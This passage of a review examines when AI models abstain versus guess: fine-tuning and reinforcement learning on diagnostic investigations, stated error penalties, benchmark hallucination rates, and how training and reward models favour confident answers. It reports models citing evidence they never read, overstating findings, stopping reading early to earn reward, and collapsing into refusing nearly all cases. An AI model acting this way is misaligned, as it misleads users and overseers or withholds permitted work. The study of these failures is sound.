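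GPT-6 Sol's drop is large partly because the test used the model's own citations to define the grounds. With only 23 cases, the fine-tuned model's drop could plausibly be from 9 to 44 points. Its advantage over the untrained model is clear only when the researchers add the server cases.

### What the examples taught

GPT-6 Sol wrote the 545 training examples with access to the official analysis and the correct decision, so they mostly show how to reach a known conclusion rather than how to search for an unknown one. With fine-tuning, the share of the small model's answers that overstated the evidence fell from 97% to 35%, and the share of its causal claims that cited supporting evidence it had read rose from 26% to 78%. Before fine-tuning, in a case about a passenger whose coat was caught in a train door, the model cited six items it never opened, two of which did not exist.

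Fine-tuning barely improved the model's ability to find causes, but it changed how the model presented its findings. The model named the right cause in 54% of cases before fine-tuning and 56% afterwards. Answers that named the right cause without overstating the evidence rose from 3% to 43%, compared with 9% for Gemini. Overstatement fell partly because 27% of the fine-tuned model's answers made no causal claim. Those answers can't explain the rise to 43%, which counts only answers that named the right cause.

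These figures depend heavily on the judge. GPT-6 Sol both wrote the training examples and graded the answers, so it may have favoured answers in the style of its own examples. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers, it rated 63% of the fine-tuned model's and 42% of Gemini's as right and not overstated, a much smaller gap than GPT-6 Sol found. Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol agreed on whether an answer overstated its evidence in only half of a sample of 50 answers, none of which came from Gemini. Still, these two judges and a third, Grok 4.7, all found overstatement much rarer in models trained on Nautil than in the others.

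Fine-tuning did not make the abstentions more useful. When the fine-tuned model left a case open, it named specific missing evidence only 32% of the time. The answer that listed both the unsupervised cylinder test and the missing maintenance records was better than usual for this model. Gemini named specific missing evidence in all 24 cases it left open. Engineers would learn more from Gemini's abstentions, but Gemini would abstain less often when the evidence was weak.

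The model learned to leave cases open from training examples that did so. When the researchers left out every investigation that ended with CASE NOT CLOSED, the resulting model never left an undetermined case open, and it overstated the evidence in 84% of its answers. Training on too few examples caused the opposite problem, as a model trained on a tenth of the data closed only 7% of the cases it should have closed.

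The form of the examples also mattered. They included a ledger that marked each hypothesis as open, favoured or weakened and cited the evidence for every change. Removing the grounds lowered the closing rate by 26 points with the ledger and 9 points without it, although this comparison is also uncertain because there were so few cases. Balanced accuracy was slightly higher without the ledger, at 76.3, so an evaluation based only on accuracy would have favoured leaving it out.

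Instructions alone did not produce the same restraint. When the researchers asked the untrained model to keep such a ledger, its balanced accuracy rose only to 55.3 and it still overstated in 95% of its answers. Abstain-R1, a smaller model that others had trained to abstain on single questions, ended 44% of its investigations without stating either decision. That training apparently did not prepare it for investigations with many steps.

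Restraint can also lead a model to leave a case open when the evidence establishes the cause. In one aviation case, an engine stopped soon after the pilot switched to the left fuel tank. Investigators had found an extra, unguarded valve switched on, and tests showed that fuel from the left tank could reach the engine only when the valve was off. Gemini interpreted the results correctly and closed the case. The fine-tuned model misinterpreted them and responded with a question about whether there had been water in the fuel. The version after reinforcement learning interpreted them correctly but still left the case open.

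### Rewarding the decision to close

The fine-tuned model left too many cases open, so Bi and colleagues trained it further with reinforcement learning. Each attempt scored +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, and no judge assessed the answer. Balanced accuracy rose from 69.2 to 83.3, about the same as GPT-6 Sol's.

This value function implies an answer threshold of one half. If the model thinks a case should close with probability *p*, closing earns 2*p* − 1 on average and leaving it open earns 1 − 2*p*, so closing is better when *p* is above 0.5. To raise the threshold to 75%, the researchers would have had to deduct five points instead of one for wrongly closing a case. They didn't test that, and heavier penalties might have made the model too reluctant to close. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model identifies the right cause, so a model that closes a closable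 case but blames the wrong part still earns the full point.

Other qualities got worse after reinforcement learning, as one might expect with such a reward. Removing the grounds now lowered the closing rate by 16 points, compared with 26 before training, and by only 5 in the 20 cases without repeated facts. The share of answers that addressed the main alternative explanation fell from 38% to 17%. On the 20 largest files, the model closed 93% of the closable cases when it chose its own evidence, although it read only a small part of each file. When it received the whole file, it closed 61% and matched the main cause more often. This pattern suggests that the model had learned to stop reading too early, although the two modes also used different instructions.

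As a remedy, the researchers tried rewarding the quality of the answer as well. After each attempt, a judge filled in a checklist on whether the cause was right, whether the answer overstated the evidence and, for open cases, whether it named what was missing. When they added this score to every attempt, the model moved towards never closing a case. After ten training steps, it closed only 17% of the cases it should have closed.

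On the checklist, the nearly silent model had the best average quality score of all the trained versions and overstated the evidence in only 19% of its answers. But its balanced accuracy was 56.7, not far above that of a system that never closes a case.

The researchers think the way the algorithm learns probably explains this. The model makes eight attempts at a case, and the algorithm favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight make the wrong decision, a reward for the decision alone scores them all the same. The checklist still ranks them, so training favours some wrong answers over others, and this seems to have made the model less likely to close cases. Adding the quality score only when the decision was right avoided the collapse, but balanced accuracy then rose only to 73.0.

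The score of 83.3 may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers also used 22 of the 64 main test cases to help choose which stage of training to keep. The model scored 86.4 on the remaining 42, but the source-only rule scores 98.3 on those cases, so they can't show that the model's judgement is sound.

The trained models also struggled outside the fields they were trained on. The researchers assembled 141 cases from other fields, including pipeline accidents, medical cases and faults in cloud systems. Within individual fields, no model was clearly better than chance at deciding when to close a case. All 18 cloud faults had an identifiable cause, yet the fine-tuned model closed none of them, and the version after reinforcement learning closed 7%. Gemini closed 94%, but so did the untrained model, which closes almost every case.

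## Do language models abstain more when errors are said to cost more?

Training a model on hundreds of worked investigations is expensive, and the models trained on Nautil struggled outside the fields they had practised. A cheaper method is to tell the model the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues call a question an open rubric if it makes clear how errors and abstentions affect the score. One added sentence is enough, for example that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. An outage team that had worked out λ from its own costs could put that number in its request. This helps only if the model abstains more often as the stated penalty rises, and abstains on the right questions.

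### Four models and a stated rule

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. All four models now have stronger successors. Each model answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The researchers gave the question alone in some runs, and in others added a statement that abstaining would earn 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 of a point. These credits equal the answer thresholds for error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. When the credit was 0, the researchers also told the model to make its best guess.

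All four models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher. The researchers also wanted to know whether stating the rule would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces errors. In their method, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first one, and if not, it abstains. (When the rule called for a best guess, the model chose the better of the two answers instead.)

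The table shows each model's average score per question, first with a single answer and then with this check. At λ = 0, the score is the share of questions the model got right.

| Model | No rule stated, λ = 0 | No rule stated, λ = 1 | Rule stated, λ = 0 | Rule stated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
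| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at the first column would reject it and miss the reduction in errors. The second column takes away one point for each error (λ = 1), so the gap between the first two columns is the error rate. Gemini's error rate fell from 28% to 9%. Per 100 questions, it gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones, so the check improves its score at any penalty above about 0.53. GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones, so its threshold is about 0.23.

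Once the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would consistently encourage developers to adopt such methods. The results at λ = 1 and above support this, but the result at zero is weaker evidence because the check no longer makes the system abstain there. Instead, it picks the better of two guesses, which is a different method and would be unlikely to lower accuracy.

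### Stating the penalty compared with asking twice

In the same table, telling the models that λ was 1 raised their single-answer scores by 0.03 for Gemini, 0.13 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Grok and 0.07 for Claude. Asking for a second answer without mentioning scoring raised them by 0.09, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.07. The second answer therefore raised scores at least as much as the instruction for three of the models, and almost as much for Grok. Using both raised scores more than using either alone.

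At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. A system that correctly estimated its chance of being right and followed the rule would answer only when its expected score was above zero, so it could not average below zero over thousands of questions. The models must have overestimated their chances or failed to apply the rule.

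Stating the rule had little effect on Gemini. Without it, about 28% of Gemini's answers were wrong. With a stated threshold of 75%, its score at λ = 3 was negative, which means that more than 25% were still wrong, so stating the rule reduced the share by about three points at most. The second-answer check had a much larger effect. Based on the published figures, Gemini with the check and no stated rule would have scored 0.61 − 3 × 0.09 = 0.34 at the same penalty. GPT-5 would have scored about zero, and the other two models would still have scored below zero.

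These models therefore abstained more when the stated penalty for errors was higher, but the increase was much too small. The safety prompt in Handler and colleagues' medical tests had a similarly limited effect.

The models were better at following a rule that favored guessing. With no rule stated, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the questions. When it was told that only right answers counted, its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46. Guessing on request is probably easier because, unlike abstaining at the right moments, it doesn't require a model to estimate its own accuracy.

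The negative scores at λ = 9 are less reliable than those at λ = 3, because a larger penalty magnifies grading errors. An older model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. When a grader marks a right answer as wrong at λ = 9, the tested model loses 9 points instead of gaining 1. If that happened to 2% of all the answers, a model that answered every question would average 0.2 points lower per question.

The check calls the model three times for each question instead of once, and Kalai and colleagues did not account for the extra calls when comparing scores. It also misses any error that the model makes twice. Two guesses at an obscure fact will often differ, but misleading evidence may well lead the model to the same wrong answer both times. An assistant that mistook the Cloudflare outage for an attack on the first run could easily do so again on the second.

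### What newer models score under a penalty

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark with a penalty of λ = 1. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields that include law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero at launch, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. In October 2026 the company replaced the questions with a set of 3,000, removing those that had become too easy, adding new ones and fixing some that were ambiguous or faulty. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on this harder set, with a score of 67 on a scale from −100 to 100.

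The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate". This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, whether it was wrong, gave a partial answer or declined. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon, one of Google's Gemini 4 models, answered 58% of the questions correctly when set to a high level of reasoning, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Out of 100 questions, it failed to answer 42 correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of those, or about 4.6, and left the other 37 or so unanswered or partly answered. Subtracting the 4.6 wrong answers from the 58 right ones gives 53.4, which agrees with the published score of 54, allowing for rounding.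 Only about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong.

The table shows the same calculation for four models, along with the scores they would get under heavier penalties if they answered in the same way. Right and wrong answers are per 100 questions. Because the published figures are rounded to whole numbers, the scores could be off by several points at λ = 3 and by about ten at λ = 9.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share of answers wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 | Score at λ = 9 |
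|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57% | 13% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 11% | 7% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3 | 17.3 | 50% | 21% | 48 | 13 | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 4% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, λ. At λ = 1, Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead because it gets the most questions right. At λ = 3, it is roughly level with the two Gemini models. At λ = 9, the order of those three reverses, and Argon, which gets the fewest questions right, comes first. Fable is the better choice for an engineer who can check a suggested fact in a minute, and Argon for someone who has to act on the answer without checking it.

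OpenAI's models are closer to Anthropic's in style. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50% in the October comparison. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second only to Fable in accuracy. Models with similar net scores can differ widely in how many wrong answers they give. On the original question set, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra. Argon gave about 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions, while GPT-6 Astra gave about 19 but also got 13 more right. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Argon would have scored about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 6.

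Fable has the highest hallucination rate in the table, yet its answers are more reliable than those of Opus 5.5. It declines or gets wrong so few questions that its 12 errors make up more than half of them. LFM3-1.7B, by contrast, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%. Its name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, and a model that small can't store many obscure facts, so its low rate presumably means that it declines most questions, which is commendable but doesn't make it useful.

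The unusual denominator has a stranger effect on the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable correctly answered one more question in every hundred, instead of declining it. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to its index score. But its 12 errors would be divided by 20 instead of 21, raising its hallucination rate from 57% to 60% and subtracting about 0.14 points, so the extra right answer would lower its score overall. The same weights give a more sensible result for Gemini 4 Carbon, where one more wrong answer in place of an abstention would lower the score by about 1.4 times as much as one more right answer would raise it.

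Despite this flaw, the index is a step towards the change in the main rankings that Kalai and colleagues recommend. It rewards abstaining over guessing, but only in a component that makes up a twentieth of the total.

The scores seem fairly trustworthy. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models the scores on the two parts were almost identical (correlation 0.991). If developers had trained their models on the published questions, the scores on those questions should have been noticeably higher. The hallucination rate is more sensitive to the choice of questions and model settings. Argon's was 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. Repairing the faulty questions may have helped Argon more because mistakes in the answer key can account for a large share of the errors counted against a model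 that makes few of its own. Carbon's rate also varied with its settings, from 4% at medium reasoning to 11% at high.

AA-Omniscience applies the same penalty to every model, so it can't show whether Fable or Carbon would abstain more if the question said that errors were penalized three or nine times as heavily. It does show that the overconfidence of early 2026 was not a fixed property of language models. Three of the four models in the table were right on more than 85% of the questions they answered, which would satisfy a 75% threshold. The questions differ from SimpleQA's, so the improvement can't be measured exactly.

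### Errors that a stated penalty may miss

People rarely tell a chatbot how bad an error would be for them. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* examines chatbots in something close to ordinary use. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand, checking whether they were accurate, up to date, balanced and consistent from day to day, and whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and named good sources.

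Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave one answer for the whole of the United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

A stated penalty probably would not prevent many of these errors. A model abstains when it estimates that its chance of being right is low, and if it has no information that a rule has changed, that estimate won't fall. Asking twice could catch an answer that varies between attempts, but not an outdated figure that the model gives every time. An outage assistant that relies on an old system diagram would have the same problem, and its engineers would need to update the diagram rather than increase the penalty.

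The missing caveats about the four nations don't fit a scale of right, wrong and abstained. When the rule differs between nations, the best reply gives each nation's rule or asks where the person lives, rather than confidently stating one rule or refusing to answer.

### When an agent should stop

An agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, can do harm through its actions as well as its answers. Several benchmarks penalize harmful actions by cancelling credit instead of deducting points. AutomationBench-AA, another test in the Intelligence Index, gives agents 657 office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Each task has objectives and guardrails that the agent must not break. The agent's score is the percentage of objectives it achieves, or zero if it breaks any guardrail.

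This gives an agent more reason to be cautious as it achieves more objectives. An agent that has achieved four of five objectives already has a score of 80%. If the last step would complete the task but might break a guardrail, the agent should take it only if it is more than 80% likely to be safe. At the start, the agent's score is zero, so even a reckless first step can't reduce it. Doing nothing and doing damage both score zero, just as abstentions and wrong answers do under binary scoring.

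Similarly, the company's version of a legal benchmark by Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other criterion. This strongly encourages a model to check its work, but doesn't give it a reason to hand in nothing when the work is doubtful. On a live system, a harmful command can leave things worse than before, so it would have to score lower than stopping.

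Instructions can also discourage an agent from stopping. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, an agent can call a tool to abandon a task. The prompt restricts the tool to impossible tasks, such as those missing an essential file, and includes the instruction "Do not use it to escape difficulty." The agent can't ask anyone a question and has to note its assumptions when it submits its work. These rules are reasonable for a test of perseverance, but an outage assistant that is missing a log should often ask for it. An agent trained mainly on tasks like AA-Briefcase's would get little practice at asking.

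### Objections to open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, among other limits of their proposal, that tests without a stated scoring rule are closer to real use, since users seldom name a threshold. A model might therefore learn to be careful only when a question mentions points and keep guessing everywhere else. They counter that students also guess more in exams than in daily life, because they know when they are in an exam and how it will be marked. Models now have the same incentive to guess in every setting, and a stated rule would let them distinguish exams from ordinary use.

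This assumes that a model given no instructions will answer ordinary questions cautiously, and the experiment gives only mixed support for that. With no rule stated, Claude Opus 4.5 was fairly cautious, but Gemini 3 Pro answered 99% of the questions, as if it were taking an exam. The objection matters less for a diagnostic assistant than for a general chatbot, because the company that installs the assistant can write a threshold into its standing instructions. The assistant may not keep to that threshold, however. After stating a threshold of 75%, for example, the company would have to measure what share of the answers are right and, if the share is too low, raise the stated figure or add a check.

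A second difficulty is that errors differ in seriousness. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the maximum load of a lift, and overstating that load is worse than understating it. A test could leave the scoring rule unstated and mark each error by its likely harm, which would measure whether a model can judge the stakes for itself. That is closer to what users need. Kalai and colleagues agree that this could be valuable but note that the harms are hard to assess. Open rubrics avoid this problem by stating a numerical penalty, so they don't test the model's own judgement of seriousness. In outage response, the penalty is at least easier to defend, since engineers can estimate the harm in minutes or money.

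The experiment also allowed only three outcomes, a deliberate simplification. Its scoring counts phrases such as "I would guess" as either an ordinary answer or no answer, and the researchers would like future tests to account for such phrases.

The largest difference between these tests and fault diagnosis is that the tests measure recall of facts. A SimpleQA question has one short answer, which the model either learned in training or did not, and it could do nothing during these tests to improve its chances. When an assistant investigates a fault, its probability of being right changes as evidence comes in. It might be 40% sure of a cause before reading a crash log and 90% sure afterwards. Under a stated threshold of 75%, it should not name the cause before reading the log, but the threshold does not instruct it to read the log.

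Artificial Analysis has a separate test, ITBench-AA, that is closer to this work. In each of its 59 incidents, an agent gets a saved record of a failure in a cloud system, including its alerts and a map of its parts, and must identify the parts that contributed to the failure. The agent scores only if it names every contributing part, and naming parts that didn't contribute lowers its score. An agent that names nothing gets no credit, so the test doesn't reward abstention when the record is insufficient. Adding an open rubric and some incidents whose records don't reveal the cause would show whether a stated penalty affects diagnosis as it affects trivia.

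## How does training teach a system to answer every question?

Telling a model the penalty for errors changes its behaviour less than it should, so much of its readiness to answer probably comes from training. Several stages of training can increase this readiness, and a company that runs a diagnostic assistant may increase it further through the way it measures success.

### Facts that appear only once

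Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining causes errors even when the training text has none, and their proof also sets a minimum error rate. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a well-calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many others the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because these appear in the text repeatedly.

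The theorem describes a model straight after pretraining. It gives no error rate for diagnosis, because faults partly follow patterns that a model can learn. However, a rare fault that engineers described in only one report may be like a person's birthday, which a model can't work out from a pattern. Later training can teach a model to abstain where its knowledge has gaps, but only if abstaining sometimes scores higher than guessing.

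### A reward for right answers only

Reinforcement learning on maths or programming commonly uses binary scoring, so an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average and an abstention earns 0. Answering therefore earns more whenever *p* is above zero. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* about rewards of +1 and −1, where an abstention gets −1 like any other failure.

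Because of this difference, training makes the model answer more often. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, favours attempts that score above the average of several attempts at the same question. Suppose that a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and that one of eight attempts is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The average score is 1/8, so the right answer is 7/8 above average and each of the other attempts is 1/8 below. These differences add up to 7/8 − 5/8 = 1/4 for the six answers and −1/4 for the two abstentions, so the model becomes more likely to answer, although five of its six answers were wrong. If none of the eight attempts is right, they all score the same, so these failures do not push the model back towards abstaining.

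*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of reward on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the models' results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, before and after training. In half of the tests, the models also received documents that might contain the answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 40.1% → 42.8% | 44.5% → 57.2% | 15.4% → 0% |
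| Qwen, no documents | 30.6% → 35.3% | 48.1% → 64.5% | 21.3% → 0.2% |
| Llama, with documents | 48.8% → 60.3% | 43.5% → 39.5% | 7.7% → 0.2% |
| Qwen, with documents | 49.0% → 53.7% | 38.4% → 45.3% | 12.6% → 1.0% |

After training, abstention almost disappeared in all four tests. Without documents, Llama gave 2.7 more right answers per 100 questions and 12.7 more wrong ones, which is an improvement only if the error penalty λ is below about 0.21. With documents, it gave 11.5 more right answers and 4 fewer wrong ones, presumably because training had made it better at using the documents, and this outweighed the loss of its abstentions. A right-or-wrong reward can therefore make a system more reliable overall while teaching it almost never to abstain.

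Fine-tuning on example answers can have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the reference answers to factual questions, without documents, it stopped abstaining on CRAG and got 71.1% of the questions wrong. Every training example contained an answer, so the training included no case in which declining was correct.

Developers can bring this problem into training when they also use tests with binary scoring as training material. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

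### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how much reinforcement finetuning reduces a model's willingness to abstain. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, each ending with an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A model earned 1 for solving a solvable problem or refusing an unanswerable one. Anything else earned 0, so refusing a solvable problem scored the same as answering it wrongly. Ordinary training included no unanswerable problems, so a refusal never earned anything.

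The researchers then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. The first contained school maths problems, the second factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and the third competition problems that another AI model had altered by removing something essential or making it vague. After ordinary training, the models refused at most 16% of the questions in any set, and in most cases 2% or less. They had not been especially cautious before training, but they became less so. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable school problems before training and 8% afterwards.

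In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones. The table compares refusals after ordinary training and after this mixed training. Its last column gives the largest loss of accuracy on any of five sets of answerable maths problems.

| Model | School maths refused | Factual questions refused | Altered competition maths refused | Largest loss of accuracy |
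|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 7 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 10 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 4 points |

Three of the models regained far more caution than they had lost. In one problem, for example, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the model must find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version omitted the starting number. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After the mixed training, it noted that the starting number and the length of the list were both unknown and wrote "I don't know".

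The smallest model barely learned to refuse, yet its accuracy still fell by 10 points on one question set. That estimate is imprecise because the set has only 40 questions, even though the researchers averaged eight runs. The same model refused about 90% of unanswerable questions when such questions made up 30% of its training data, so the share needed to teach refusal varies from model to model.

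A model that could not tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones would have had little reason to refuse more often. If it thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability *q*, refusing earns an average reward of *q*. Answering earns (1 − *q*)*p*, where *p* is its chance of solving the problem if it has a solution. With *q* at 10%, answering is better whenever *p* is above about 11%. The large rise in refusals therefore suggests that the models could recognise many unanswerable problems once they were rewarded for doing so.

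This reward still doesn't encourage a model to refuse answerable problems that are too hard for it, since a wrong answer and a refusal both earn zero. Shi and colleagues tested refusal only on unanswerable factual questions and accuracy only in maths, so a model that refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also have begun to refuse answerable ones. They counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" as a refusal, which would have missed responses that explained what was missing in other words.

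Training examples mattered in the same way for diagnosis. A model trained only on those of Nautil's investigations that had closed never left an undetermined case open.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models abstain less often than other models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might be expected to help them notice gaps in a question. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that have no known answer, omit necessary facts, rest on a false premise or otherwise don't allow a definite answer. In one example, a dog's owner knows the dose of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

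The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24% on questions where the models should have abstained, including maths and science questions. Letting the models reason for longer generally raised their accuracy but left abstention unchanged or reduced it further. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing information, the 20 models in the study almost never abstained when they should have.

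The comparison covers only two pairs of models. Both reasoning models had learned from written examples of reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The benchmark's best evidence on that effect comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples and then on people's preferences mostly increased abstention, except on questions that lacked context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention.

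Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) later confirmed the comparison with more models in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They tested six families of models, each in an ordinary and a reasoning version, and told the models that information might be missing and to abstain if it was. The reasoning versions were still better at answering than at abstaining, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than 83 people tested on similar questions.

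The models often detect that information is missing and answer anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, and then continued. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. Gu, Li and colleagues measured this gap in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026). After they trained a Qwen3 model on missing-information problems, it abstained on 63.6% of such problems, up from 21.1%. But its reasoning detected that something was missing in 77.8% of cases, so it still answered some questions it had found unanswerable.

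Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested 27 models on features added to the computer game Minecraft after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Thirteen of the models can run with or without written reasoning. When these had no documents to consult, turning reasoning on made eight of them significantly less likely to acknowledge that they lacked the answer, and made none more likely. Many of the lost abstentions became denials. Asked about copper horse armour, which was new, one model replied that the game had no such item and that the armour would therefore give no protection.

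This result depends on treating a denial as a failure to abstain, and the finding about reasoning changed when the researchers counted denials as abstentions instead. With documents available, the effect of reasoning also varied between models. For an outage assistant, counting denials as failures seems right, because an engineer who asks about a component that a colleague installed yesterday would learn nothing from a confident claim that it does not exist.

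Thakur and colleagues also tested what happens when a model can keep searching, as a diagnostic agent does. One search raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. Allowing up to two more searches lowered it to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, a model abstained on a question about an unfamiliar creature after the first search, but later answered it using a passage about a similar creature. An agent investigating an outage could make the same mistake by relying on records of a similar earlier fault.

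### Do people and reward models prefer confident answers?

Developers also train models on people's judgements. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and developers then use its scores in reinforcement learning. If the reward model gives lower scores to replies that express uncertainty, the assistant will learn not to express it.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including a leading one, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. A good reward model should score a right answer above a wrong one however they are worded, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. All five scored the confident wrong answer higher. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average. The researchers reduced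 this bias by removing a single component from the models' internal representations.

Earlier work supports this. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to replies that stated more confidence, regardless of quality. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The people who supplied judgements for the training data similarly disliked hedges but did not prefer emphasis. People may therefore reward an assistant for leaving out expressions of doubt without wanting it to sound certain.

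The evidence from users is more mixed and less direct. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that people felt less respected by a chatbot designed to be objective than by an ordinary or a flattering one, but it studied agreement with the user rather than confidence about facts. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people perceived invented answers as more confident than refusals, and that a system that refused some questions did not seem more confident when it did answer. Users may therefore give an assistant no credit for withholding its weaker answers.

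However, people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) agreed that they wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, especially when the stakes were high. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which well-expressed uncertainty increased users' trust, satisfaction and performance. The bias in reward models is therefore much better established than a general preference among users. The bias also does not necessarily determine the outcome of training, since preference training mostly increased abstention in the Tülu models.

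### What a company sees when it rewards answers

After a developer has trained a model, the operator of a diagnostic product can change its behaviour further by fine-tuning it on conversations that users rated highly, or by comparing several sets of instructions and keeping the one with the best results. Both methods favour whatever raises the chosen measure. The experiments above used maths problems, trivia and artificial preferences, so applying their findings to commercial outage tools is an inference.

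In this invented example, an operator changes an assistant so that it names a cause more often. Before the change, it names a cause in 60 of 100 outages and is wrong in 6. Afterwards, it names a cause in 90, but only half of the 30 additional answers are right. Users rate any definite answer 4.5 out of 5 and an abstention 2.5. Engineers close 80% of tickets within a day when the assistant names the right cause, 60% when it names a wrong one and 50% when it names none.

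| Result for 100 outages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Causes named | 60 | 90 |
| Average user rating | 3.7 | 4.3 |
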